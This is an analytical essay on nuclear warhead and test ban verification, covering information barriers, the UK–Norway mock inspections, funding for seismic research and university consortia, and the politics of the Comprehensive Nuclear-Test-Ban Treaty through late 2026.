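Shea, who had run the IAEA's office for the initiative, and Laura Rockwood, one of its lawyers, told the seminar that this was a lost opportunity. In *Nuclear Disarmament*, they argue that states could still use the model agreement. They had spent years on the project and could hardly be neutral about it, but the sequence of events supports them. Research had produced trained people and working prototypes, and both governments had believed in the results enough to plan equipment for a real site. The initiative still failed when the politics changed. The science was also unfinished, however, because nobody had worked out how inspectors could trust a machine they were not allowed to look inside.

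### From detector to coloured light

The machine combines ordinary radiation detectors with an information barrier, the equipment and procedures that hide the measurements and release only a yes or a no. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the design that American, Russian and IAEA experts agreed on.

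An operator places the container in a shielded chamber, where a germanium detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming out. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so a computer can confirm that plutonium is present and work out the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. Weapon designers want little plutonium-240, because it splits spontaneously and gives off stray neutrons. A second detector records how often several of these neutrons arrive at nearly the same time, which indicates the amount of plutonium-240. The computer then uses that amount and the isotope ratio to calculate the total mass of plutonium.

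The computer compares the results with the agreed thresholds and turns on a light for each. It has no hard drive and holds secret data only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If anyone breaks into the system during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power.

Russia's weapons laboratory at Sarov eventually built a system of this kind, called AVNG, and demonstrated it in June 2009, nearly seven years after the initiative had ended. Livke, Hauck and colleagues, in *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG*, give its thresholds. The plutonium had to weigh more than 2 kilograms, and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 had to be below 0.1. They also describe four cans of plutonium oxide that Russian technicians made to test it. A machine that worked perfectly would give these answers:

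| Plutonium in the can | Isotope ratio | Above 2 kg? | Ratio below 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 kg | 0.072 | Red | Green |
| 3.48 kg | 0.072 | Green | Green |
| 1.00 kg | 0.254 | Red | Red |
| 2.01 kg | 0.107 | Green | Red |

The last can exceeds the mass threshold by about six grams, so a one percent measurement error could turn its green light red. A wrong light near a threshold may reflect only a small measurement error, and the inspector has no number showing how close the measurement was to the threshold.

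The can that passes both tests is more worrying, because it was obviously not a warhead. It held powder that technicians at Mayak had extracted from spent power-reactor fuel. About 91 percent of its plutonium was plutonium-239, a little less than the 93 percent that Shea gives as typical for weapons. *Technical Statement of Work for the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues, 2001), an American specification for the Mayak store, added a test for whether the plutonium was metal. That test would catch the powder, but not a lump of plutonium metal of the right size. More tests make a fake harder and more expensive to build, but the inspector also learns a little more about the real weapon from each one.

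This matters a great deal for dismantlement, because a state with plenty of plutonium could give up a few kilograms of it to keep a warhead. It matters less for a store of surplus plutonium, where the aim is to lock up the material whatever its shape.

### Why both sides have to trust the same box

The host worries that the box will secretly store or transmit what it measures, while the inspector worries that somebody has rigged it to show a green light whatever it measures. Whichever side supplies the box, the other has reason to be suspicious. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* therefore requires both parties to approve all equipment as unable to acquire sensitive information and able to perform only the agreed tasks. Checking AI chips without exposing what they compute poses a similar difficulty.

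Under the Trilateral Initiative, the host country would have manufactured the equipment and certified that it did not leak secrets. Inspectors would then have had to check for themselves that the equipment was genuine. Shea called this step, known as authentication, the IAEA's most challenging task. The designers' best idea was to give the machine two modes. In open mode, inspectors could measure unclassified plutonium and see all the data, while in secure mode they saw only the lights. The security circuits were connected to the measuring equipment only through the power supply, so the equipment should behave the same way in both modes.

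Two American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostic data. Their builders lost a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested a private display that would show error codes to the host alone, but an inspector would have to be sure that the host was only reading the codes and not interfering with the machine.

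Britain and Norway tried designing the box together through the UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007 and was the first collaboration on this subject between a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear one. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) built one prototype, and two Norwegian institutes built another to the same design. Both prototypes used standard commercial parts in separate modules. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to swap any module for a spare, and could then take the original away to examine it. After a measurement, the inspector could still check everything except the module that had processed the secret data.

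The 2009 prototypes could recognise only cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for plutonium. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes a later version that measured real plutonium samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. The team wrote the software in two programming languages to find out which version would be easier to check. It called the result a research tool and warned that using it in a real inspection would be difficult.

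The project also published its design, code and performance data so others could look for mistakes. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (*Investigating the method of UK*, 2019) re-analysed some of the original measurements. They reported discrepancies in how the software fitted the peaks in the gamma-ray spectrum, and said the project had paid too little attention to background radiation. Most of them worked for Norwegian institutes that had taken part in the initiative, so the check was not fully independent, though it was more scrutiny than a secret device would have received. Norwegian researchers later tried the method on spent reactor fuel (Syed, Husviet and colleagues, *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*).

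### Torland and Luvania

Inspections need people and procedures as well as equipment, and the UK–Norway Initiative spent much of its effort rehearsing them. Officials and scientists from the British defence ministry and AWE worked with four Norwegian institutes, including NORSAR, which does seismic monitoring. VERTIC, a London non-governmental organisation that studies verification, took part as an independent observer.

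The planners invented two countries. Torland, which had nuclear weapons, had promised to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs. It invited inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons, to follow the dismantlement of one bomb. To reduce the risk of passing on real secrets, the partners swapped roles, with Norwegians playing Torland and the British playing the inspectors. The exercises took place in Norway, and the bomb contained cobalt-60 instead of plutonium.

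Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes how the inspectors first visited in December 2008 to get to know the site, then returned in June 2009 to follow the dismantlement over several days. The hosts used managed access, a set of rules that lets outsiders into a secret place without letting them see or record too much. They took away phones and watches, searched the inspectors with a metal detector and draped covers over sensitive objects. They also supplied the pens and numbered notepads, and read every note before it left the building.

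The inspectors first swept the empty rooms with radiation monitors for anything hidden there. They then sealed the openings through which somebody could remove material. The hosts had supplied the seals, so the inspectors added a pattern of their own, glitter scattered at random in glue. They photographed each seal and later flicked between the old and new pictures, because a replacement seal would have a different pattern. At each stage, the information barrier checked that the right container still held the radioactive source, and it gave a green light all four times.

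Some of the problems were very ordinary:

- Seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found it almost impossible to seal the vehicles satisfactorily.
- Torland had too few staff. At times the inspectors outnumbered their hosts, and some had the chance to take measurements unsupervised.
- Covered tools remained in the dismantlement room. The inspectors could not seal them, because the technicians needed them, and could not be sure that nothing was hidden underneath.
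- Both sides thought the first visit had settled most of the rules, but many details still needed negotiation on the spot.

None of the measures could show that the object was an Odin bomb. The hosts offered documents with serial numbers and dates, but a state that could fake a bomb could also fake the documents. Even so, both teams reported high confidence that they had met their obligations. The inspectors called Torland's cooperation exemplary, and relations had become friendlier over the week.

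In December 2010 the partners rehearsed an inspection with a less cooperative host. This time the British played the host country, Torland, in a low-security building on an AWE site. Norwegians played the inspectors, and some of them had worked as inspectors for the OPCW. The planners told the hosts to put security first and volunteer no information. According to *The United Kingdom*, the UK-Norway Initiative's report on the exercise, Torland refused to provide floor plans or describe how the weapon container was made, and limited each visit to 75 minutes and four inspectors.

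The two sides had not agreed on what "the facility" meant. The Norwegians thought it was the room with the container, while the hosts thought it was the whole building, including the area where everybody had to put on protective clothing. Changing therefore used up much of the 75 minutes. The inspectors could choose seals at random, keep one set to take apart, and watch the other until it went onto the container. This is a sensible way to check equipment that the host supplies, but both sides lost sight of the seals before they were attached. The inspectors completed their tasks but reported low confidence in the results.

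The two exercises involved different tasks, buildings and people, and the planners had expected an unhappy outcome in 2010, so they were not a controlled comparison. Still, the 2009 inspectors could not prove that the bomb was real, and they left confident partly because their hosts had been helpful. This is worrying because a state that meant to cheat would also have reason to be helpful.

The initiative noticed this and decided to study it. With King's College London, it ran six exercises between 2013 and early 2015 for students from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The researchers defined confidence as a judgement based on evidence, and trust as a belief about somebody's intentions. They controlled the technical information and human factors, and used interviews and questionnaires to see how these affected the students' assessments. Norway and the United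 Kingdom concluded from their work that verification must be able to produce high confidence however little the parties trust each other. By that standard, inspectors' own reports of how confident they feel are weak evidence that a method works. A better test would have some hosts cheat in secret and count how often the inspectors catch them.

### What allies did in private

Britain also had a second partner, the United States. The two countries began working together on warhead verification in 2000, but Britain said nothing about it publicly for more than a decade. A 1958 agreement lets them share weapon secrets, so they could use real objects. Plant infers that they took measurements on Chevaline warheads, a retired British type that Britain was dismantling. In 2011 they rehearsed a complete dismantlement at Burghfield, where Britain assembles its warheads, using a realistic mock-up with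 real fissile material and imitation explosives. The results evidently raised questions, because later measurement campaigns focused on understanding them in more detail. Plant says the experience strongly influenced Britain's research for years.

The most realistic work was therefore also the least open, and it was done by countries with the least reason to suspect each other. Norway and Sweden joined Britain and the United States to try to narrow the gap between realistic and open work. In October 2017 the four countries held a two-week exercise called LETTERPRESS at Honington, a former nuclear bomber base in England, using casings from a retired British bomb. The exercise dealt with withdrawing warheads from deployment, which is more likely to come up in a treaty soon than dismantling them. A senior Swedish participant told Plant that they had learned more there than in any other two weeks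 of their life.

### The Partnership

In December 2014, the United States and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, announced a much larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification. It first met in March 2015. More than 25 countries have taken part, most of them without nuclear weapons.

Its main early product was a model that follows a warhead through 14 steps, from its removal from a missile or aircraft to the disposal of its materials. Plant says the model came largely from a British concept. The model lets a country with no weapon secrets work on one part of the problem, such as sealing a container for transport, and see where that part fits. The first phase dealt with dismantling a single warhead in isolation. The second covered harder questions, including how to verify the size of a whole stockpile. Two of the partners, France and Germany,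 also tested procedures in practice, in an exercise at the Jülich research centre in 2019 and another in 2022.

Russia and China sent observers during the first phase but did not become full partners. This is a serious gap, since any large reduction in warheads would need Russia and probably China to accept the methods. Russia has the expertise, as the machine built at Sarov shows. British experts met Chinese weapon scientists at their laboratory in Mianyang around 2014, but neither government has publicly mentioned further meetings. The Soviet Union took part in the Geneva seismologists' work from the beginning, so they could test what it would accept, whereas the Partnership has mostly been able to persuade countries that were already willing.

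### Research or performance?

The case for this work is that it trains people and gives non-nuclear states a part in disarmament. Both claims have some support. In 2007 officials worried that even talking to Norway might break the NPT, but within a decade such discussions had become routine. The Norwegians told Plant that the 2010 exercise had convinced them that Britain's security objections were genuine. The British said that Norwegian colleagues had challenged their long-held opinions. Other countries will be more likely to trust any future dismantlement treaty if their own experts understand how the inspections work.

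Plant asks whether such research can also be for show, letting a government look busy with disarmament while it keeps its weapons. He had taken part in the work himself, helping to present the UK–Norway information barrier to the Partnership in 2016. He points out that Britain took its research abroad at a politically convenient time. In March 2007 more than a quarter of Labour MPs voted against their own government's plan to keep nuclear weapons. That June the foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said she wanted Britain to be a "disarmament laboratory". Plant does not think political convenience was the only motive, and he calls the record mixed.

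His case rests partly on the British programme's small budget, which he estimates at £2–3 million a year, or less than 0.01 percent of spending on nuclear weapons. His own figures, which include more than £40 billion for the weapons over ten years, give about 0.05 to 0.08 percent, which is still very little. The United States gives university groups alone about $5 million a year for this kind of research, while Britain had funded no technical work independent of AWE. But small budgets don't prove bad faith. Finland's chemists did useful work for less, although they didn't have to build a mock weapons plant.

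The UK–Norway Initiative published its problems, including peeling seals and confused escorts, but the four countries behind LETTERPRESS gave only general briefings. They had first promised a model verification protocol, which a treaty could have copied with few changes. By 2018 they were offering "model verification strategies" instead. Plant suspects that Britain and the United States had become uneasy as the work came closer to a real commitment.

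A government could make a show of disarmament and still do good research, just as Vela Uniform served both a test ban and military intelligence. So it is probably more useful to ask whether the research ever makes the government give something up or change what it does than to look for ministers' motives. A government that means to use the results would design its new weapons buildings so that inspectors could work in them. Britain has said only that it will consider how its new assembly facility might help. Such a government would also bring in the military unit that already handles arms control visits and say under what conditions it would accept inspections, but Plant found that Britain had done neither.

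Britain's actual reductions also count against it. Britain cut its stockpile for years without letting anyone verify the cuts. In 2021 it raised the ceiling on its warheads to 260 and stopped publishing how many were operational. The Trilateral Initiative looks better by the same test, because it was preparing equipment for a particular store and an agreement that the states could not revoke. But the two governments dropped the initiative before either took effect.

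An exercise with a real warhead would provide the most convincing evidence. Britain let American scientists take measurements while it was dismantling old warheads, so foreign visits are evidently possible. Inspectors from a non-nuclear state could track a retired warhead by its seals and containers without measuring the weapon itself. That would not solve the initialisation problem, but the British government would be taking a risk that it does not take with a cobalt source in Norway.

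## Keeping researchers in the field between treaties

Britain and the United States have studied warhead verification for decades without a treaty to apply it to, and the researchers can continue only while their governments stay interested. The effect of fading interest is easier to see in seismology, because the National Research Council has published ARPA's spending on it for each year from 1970 to 1987.

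### What inflation hid

The figures cover basic research and the development of arrays, but not the Air Force's monitoring operations. The last column adjusts a few of the figures for inflation using the US consumer price index.

| Year | ARPA seismic research ($ million) | At 1970 prices ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 31 | 31 |
| 1971 | 20 | 19 |
| 1974 | 10 | 7.9 |
| 1979 | 8 | 4.3 |
| 1983 | 18 | 7.0 |
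| 1987 | 16 | 5.5 |

Adjusted for inflation, the budget fell by 86 percent in the 1970s. It fell by three-quarters in dollar terms, while prices nearly doubled between 1970 and 1979. The budget rose to $18 million in 1982 and 1983, but in real terms the 1983 budget was still worth less than a quarter of the 1970 budget.

Starting from 1970 makes the decline look worse than it was. Vela Uniform spent about $20 million a year on seismology on average in the 1960s, and the $31 million for 1970 probably includes the last of the heavy spending on building large arrays, which was a one-time expense for ARPA. Measured from 1971, the real fall was still a severe 78 percent.

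ARPA's seismic budget fell from $12 million to $9 million between 1976 and 1978, just as the government began to question whether the Soviet Union was keeping to the 150-kiloton limit.

Universities did better than the total suggests. They received around $6 million a year from ARPA until 1983, plus about $0.5 million from the Air Force's basic research office. The ARPA money was a fifth of the agency's seismic budget in 1970 and three-quarters of it in 1979, so most of the cuts must have fallen on arrays and contractors. But by 1983, $6 million bought less than 40 percent of what it had in 1970, so a department with a steady grant could afford fewer students each year even if nobody decided to cut its funding.

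### From research to systems

From 1983, an Air Force laboratory administered ARPA's basic research money, and ARPA spent a growing share of its budget on regional arrays and on computers for the Center for Seismic Studies. The arrays and computers later proved useful for the test ban. However, a government can postpone basic research more easily than a system under construction, which has contractors and deadlines, because a year or two can pass before anyone notices the difference.

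In 1990 Congress took money from ARPA to set up "a university based research program" in the Air Force's basic research office. This programme awarded $3.3 million a year between 1993 and 1996. The Air Force's Phillips Laboratory ran a second programme, which in 1995 pooled money from seven sources, including the State Department and the Energy Department. The two programmes together provided about $12 million a year for outside research, some of which went to companies. That was about $3 million at 1970 prices, half of what ARPA alone had once given universities.

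The move protected university research from ARPA's spending on systems, but not from yearly budget trouble. It also left researchers dependent on several sponsors, any of which could withdraw its funding.

### The cut that followed the signature

President Clinton acknowledged in August 1995 that American monitoring would not reliably detect very small tests, and he promised "a comprehensive research and development program" to improve it. He signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996. In the fiscal year that began a week later, funding for outside research fell 27 percent, from about $12 million to $8.8 million, or 23 percent counting the $0.4 million that the Energy Department still provided.

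Most of this cut came from the Energy Department, which had provided $4.4 million the year before. The Defense Department's contribution seems to have risen slightly. The Energy Department still had $69.6 million for test ban research that year, spread across four of its own laboratories, including $45.1 million for satellite systems and $11.6 million for seismic methods. The Defense Department was spending about $20 million on systems for the international data centre. So the government was still paying for verification, but more of the money was going to its own laboratories and to equipment.

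Outside researchers also had more work to do and less money to do it. The new treaty relied on four monitoring methods, and the Defense Department set aside $1.7 million of its $8.8 million for methods other than seismology. Without outside researchers, Congress could lose an independent check like the one university seismologists had provided in the dispute over Soviet tests.

The Defense Department reorganised its programmes at the same time. It had asked a panel of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the two Air Force programmes. Soon after the panel started work, the department announced it would eliminate both. It merged their budgets with ARPA's and chose a new agency to manage the outside research. The panel worried that this agency had no experience of supporting basic research at universities.

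### Why researchers left, and what might have kept them

In its 1997 report, the panel blamed unstable funding for the absence of many leading seismologists from the Air Force programme. The National Academies warned that if budgets fluctuate widely, universities and companies will not commit to the work, the best researchers will move to other fields, and promising young ones will not enter. This is plausible, because a doctorate takes several years and a professor whose grant is in doubt every year can't safely promise a student a place.

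The evidence is weaker than the warning suggests, because the report does not count the researchers who left or compare them with those who stayed. The panel came from the Council's Committee on Seismology and was recommending more money for its own field, as the Berkner Panel had done in 1959. The Air Force programme issued 57 grants and contracts, so plenty of people did apply. If all 57 date from 1993 to 1996, they averaged about $230,000 each. To a leading scientist with other funding, the small size of the grants may have mattered as much as the uncertainty.

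The panel's first remedy was a multi-year commitment, which would let universities hire people and take on students. It also wanted basic research to be peer reviewed by scientists who understood both the science and the programme's purpose. Officials themselves could choose contractors for the more applied work. Reviewers from earthquake research or abroad would help avoid Vela Uniform's problem of applicants judging each other's proposals.

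The panel also wanted "firewalls" between basic research and systems development, so that overruns on a computer contract could not use up the research budget. Researchers would still hear what the monitoring system's operators needed, but would not have to drop a long project whenever those needs changed.

The panel also proposed a shared testbed that would copy the main parts of the international monitoring system and the American data centre, with live data and an archive. University researchers could try new methods on the signals that analysts receive, using software similar to the analysts' own. Experts could also meet there to examine a suspicious event, and officials could learn how uncertain the results were. The panel suggested converting the prototype centre in Arlington into the testbed once the permanent centre opened in Vienna, but warned that this would need substantial money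 on top of the research budget.

The last proposal was that the Air Force monitoring centre hire more scientists with doctorates. It had already hired several well-trained seismologists while under orders to reduce its staff, and the panel found that this had brought new methods to its analysts faster. This was probably the cheapest of the proposals. It also gives students a reason to specialise in monitoring, since they can see that there are jobs in the field.

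### Earthquakes as a second source of money

Seismology survived these budgets largely because other parts of the government wanted it for other reasons. According to a National Academies history of federal earthquake research, support for seismology began to decline in 1964 as Vela Uniform achieved its research goals, and the civilian agencies turned their programmes towards earthquake hazards. In 1967 the federal government still spent only $7.4 million on earthquake research, about half of it on engineering.

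The great Alaska earthquake of 1964 changed the prospects for earthquake research in the United States. Before it, a $2 million proposal to study the San Andreas Fault "got nowhere", Wald writes in *Program History*. Creating a national programme then took about 13 years of what the geologist Robert Wallace called battles in an oral history published by the U.S. Geological Survey (1996). Congress passed the Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act in 1977. The Geological Survey and the National Science Foundation led the new programme, which at first aimed mainly to understand and eventually predict earthquakes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program (NEHRP)* (2017).

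This civilian money arrived two years before ARPA's seismic budget reached its lowest point, apparently by coincidence. The Geological Survey was already paying university scientists to study a suspected uplift of the ground in southern California. One of them recalls in LibreTexts' *The National Earthquake Hazard Reduction Program (NEHRP)* that the Survey's funding enlarged the pool of earthquake researchers nationwide.

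Funding for earthquake research is not steady either. Sarewitz (1991), in *Federal support for seismological research; past, present, and future*, found that over 20 years federal funding for seismology had tended to rise around the time of major California earthquakes. But the timing of earthquakes is unrelated to arms control, so a seismologist with two unreliable sponsors had more secure funding than one who relied on the Defense Department alone.

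Infrasound researchers had no comparable second sponsor. The National Research Council noted in 1997 that their field had little support outside the test ban programme. This was only one reason the field declined, but the contrast with seismology suggests that a verification field is safest when its methods are also useful to people with no interest in treaties.

A second sponsor keeps people in the discipline, but not necessarily working on verification. In 1997 the panel found little coordination between the government's explosion monitoring and the Geological Survey's earthquake monitoring, even though earthquakes would take up most of the treaty analysts' effort. Still, people who stay in the discipline can return to verification later. Paul Richards of Columbia University, who had testified to Congress on Soviet yields in 1986, was listed in 2023 as one of three Columbia seismologists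 in a new kind of university programme.

### The university consortia

The sponsor of that programme is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons and works to stop their spread. In 2014 it gave a group led by the University of Michigan $25 million over five years to work on verification. More than 20 teams had competed for the money, according to the University of Hawaiʻi, one of 13 universities in the group. The plan was to produce more than 80 graduates at all levels with close ties to the national laboratories (Pozzi (2015)).

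A second Michigan-led group, the Consortium for Monitoring, Technology and Verification, followed in 2019 with another $25 million. University of Michigan's *Nuclear nonproliferation 25 million for new tech and developing the security workforce* (2019) promised places for at least 200 students. By March 2023 the group had supported 308, who had earned 136 degrees, according to the Consortium for Monitoring, Technology, and Verification's *2023 Newsletter* (2023):

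| Level | Number |
|---|---|
| Undergraduate | 71 |
| Master's | 35 |
| Doctoral | 30 |

These totals make the programme look a little more successful than it was. More than half of the degrees were undergraduate, and the newsletter labels the last group "Ph.D. and Postdoc" in one place, so it may include people who already had doctorates. Explosion monitoring was only one of three research areas. The 30 went to universities, government, companies and national laboratories, but those who joined the laboratories may not have worked on verification, since the same laboratories design weapons. A better measure would be how many were still working on monitoring ten years later.

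Some of the training was close to a real inspection. In March 2023 a Princeton doctoral student and his professor supplied the radiation detector for a mock inspection at a former military site in Menzingen, Switzerland. The task was to confirm that no nuclear weapons were present.

Michigan's group has since dropped off the list of active consortia. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *National Nuclear Security Administration University Consortia* names four, the same number that the Energy Department gives in its budget request for 2027:

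| Consortium | Led by | Universities | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Science and Security | University of California, Berkeley | 9 | $5 million a year for five years |
| Enabling Capabilities in Technology | University of Tennessee, Knoxville | 15 | Up to $5 million a year for five years |
| Enabling Technologies and Innovation 2.0 | Georgia Institute of Technology | 12 | Up to $5 million a year for five years |
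| Nuclear Forensics | University of Florida | 16 | $5 million a year for five years |

Information about the Tennessee and Georgia groups' funding comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), and information about the Florida group's funding comes from ExecutiveGov, a news site. In December 2025, the Berkeley group won its award for the fourth time, according to the NNSA's *NNSA renews university consortium grant for research and development into nuclear science* (2025). Five-year awards are close to what the 1997 panel asked for, and a student who starts a doctorate when an award begins can probably finish before it ends.

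None of the four groups has "verification" in its name. They still work on explosion monitoring, but with broader aims. The University of Alaska Fairbanks, which runs nearly two dozen seismic and infrasound arrays, will use its share of the Georgia group's money to support two graduate researchers for five years. Boyce (2024), in *UAF receives funding to enhance nuclear proliferation detection*, quotes one of the scientists in charge, who wants to detect activities such as mining or running a reactor as well as explosions.

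The four consortia together receive up to $20 million a year. The $6 million that ARPA gave university seismologists in 1970 is worth about $50 million at 2025 prices. The comparison is inexact because universities have other sources of money, but the consortia also have to cover chemistry, reactor physics and materials science.

The consortia's $20 million is only about 2.5 percent of the NNSA's nonproliferation research budget, which the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* puts at $809 million for fiscal year 2026. The department requested $819 million for 2027, including $318 million for detecting nuclear explosions. Much of that is for satellite sensors, and it includes an increase to speed up research on small and concealed tests.

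One aim of this research, according to the request, is to monitor foreign weapons programmes "irrespective of treaties or agreements". That makes the funding more secure, because the research is useful even without a treaty. But the United States may be unable to show Russia or China a method developed for national intelligence, which would make the method less useful for persuading them that an agreement could work.

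A separate budget line for monitoring and verification funds preparation for possible arms control with Russia, China or others, though it also pays for international inspections of civil nuclear material. Its funding fell from $118 million in 2025 to $103 million in 2026. In 2027 the department plans to finish refurbishing a test facility at Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads, so specialists can practise verifying warheads there.

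## Whether mature verification science led to treaties

The main reason to keep verification researchers employed between treaties is the hope that their work will make the next agreement easier to reach. Negotiations in 1963, a little over three years after Vela Uniform began, were an early test of that hope. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but they disagreed most visibly over how often inspectors could enter the other country to investigate a suspicious tremor. Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the Kennedy administration wanted seven.

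### Three inspections or seven

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003) traces the earlier standard American figure of 20 inspections a year to sampling 20 percent of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. Soviet scientists had rightly challenged the Air Force's inflated earthquake counts, but the Air Force kept the work so secret that the Americans took several years to find the error.

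By December 1962 the United States was asking for eight to ten inspections, and The Harvard Crimson reported the following March that it had come down to seven. Better data could justify this reduction. Vela found that the Soviet Union had only a third to a half of the expected number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests. That would reduce 100 events to between 33 and 50, and inspecting a fifth of them would take seven to ten inspections. Officials may never have done this calculation, but their demand fell roughly in line with the new data.

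However, seismology could not establish whether one event in five was enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls both sides' numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. To compare the numbers in a simple model, suppose that 40 suspicious events occur in a year, five of them secret tests, and that inspectors choose events at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. Three inspections would catch at least one test about 34 percent of the time, and seven would do so about 64 percent of the time. If there were only one secret test, the chances would be 7.5 and 17.5 percent. A government would still have to decide whether three or seven inspections would deter a cheater.

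Khrushchev's number did not come from such a calculation. He believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had mentioned two to four inspections. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. Khrushchev may therefore have thought he was accepting an American offer, while the Americans took his figure as an opening bid. He answered in January that inspection was unnecessary in general and that he had accepted two or three inspections a year only to reach an agreement.

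The gap narrowed further, with Kennedy willing to consider six inspections or even five. According to an April 1963 newspaper report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, the Western ambassadors in Moscow were believed to have proposed about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. On paper, the two sides were little more than one inspection a year apart, but they still could not agree.

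So the number was probably not the main obstacle. According to SIPRI, the deeper difference was that Americans regarded promises to disarm without controls as empty, while the Soviet Union regarded inspection without disarmament as espionage. The Soviet suspicion had some basis, since in 1959 Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the country was.

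Technical advice could ease this problem a little. Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, pointed out in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that about three-quarters of all Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, so inspectors could have spent most of their time in those two remote areas. But Kennedy would not limit inspectors to earthquake regions, because a tremor in a normally quiet place would be the most suspicious.

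### Why the treaty left out underground tests

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States could keep its nuclear superiority only through energetic testing "in all environments". They also worried about verification, but even a perfect seismic network would not have removed their main objection. Their testimony against a treaty would have doomed it in the Senate.

A ban on tests in the air, in space and under water avoided both problems. It needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, and it let the weapons laboratories keep testing underground. The United States had proposed versions of it in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963, when relations improved. The governments agreed on a text by late July, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty in return for conditions on future testing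 and better national means of monitoring.

Poor seismology helped keep underground tests out of the treaty, but so did the wish to carry on testing. Better methods would have strengthened Kennedy's case against the sceptics, but they would not have persuaded the Joint Chiefs to support a ban or Khrushchev to accept inspectors.

### Adoption in New York, rejection in Washington

Seismologists were ready by the late 1960s, but talks in the late 1970s ended without a treaty. Governments did not begin negotiating the treaty they eventually signed until January 1994, mostly for political reasons. Hall (2026) writes in *30 years later* that these talks made serious progress after states extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995.

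The Geneva conference could adopt the treaty only by consensus, so India was able to block it in August 1996. Australia then took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, where a majority was enough. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it, and India did not join the treaty.

India's refusal mattered because the treaty cannot take effect until 44 particular states, including India, have all ratified it. The negotiators wanted to include every country with a serious nuclear programme, but the rule lets any one of the 44 keep the treaty from taking effect. Nine ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023.

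The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999. Ratification needed 67 votes, but only 48 senators voted for it and 51 voted against. Opponents mainly doubted that the United States could detect small or hidden tests, and that its own weapons would stay reliable if it could never test them again. Seismologists could help address only the first objection. It is hard to judge how many votes each argument changed, since a senator who disliked the treaty had reason to use both. But the treaty fell 19 votes short, so better verification alone would have had to win over at least 19 more senators.

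Later events are better evidence. A National Academies committee concluded in 2002 that a cheater could not be confident of hiding an underground test above one or two kilotons. It also thought the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing if it paid for the necessary work. A second committee reported in 2012 that the country had become better at both detecting tests and maintaining its weapons, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

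Russia's withdrawal had even less to do with seismology. President Putin presented it as matching the United States, which had never ratified the treaty. Russia said it would keep running its monitoring stations. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that Russian authorities blame Washington for the treaty's failure to take effect.

### The position in late 2026

In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech given on 9 October, the director of the Arms Control Association said that the treaty has 188 signatures and that its monitoring system works better than the negotiators had expected. The association campaigns for the treaty, but the system's record supports the director's claim about monitoring. Since 1996 only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested, and the network detected all of their tests. By February the CTBTO had certified 307 of the planned 337 facilities.

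The political position is much worse. On 30 October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) noted that some people thought he meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missiles, and that later statements by senior officials did not settle the question. Russia also threatened to resume testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which they deny.

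The most specific accusation concerns the tremor near China's Lop Nur test site in June 2020. An American official quoted in Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for new American tests. The treaty organisation could not determine the cause. It said the treaty provides ways to deal with such disputes, but only once it is in force. An on-site inspection might settle the matter, but none is possible, partly because the United States and China have not ratified the treaty.

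The two governments may be looking for a substitute. In October, Atwood and Winkie reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) that the Trump administration was pushing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention testing or the test ban. Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that the leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

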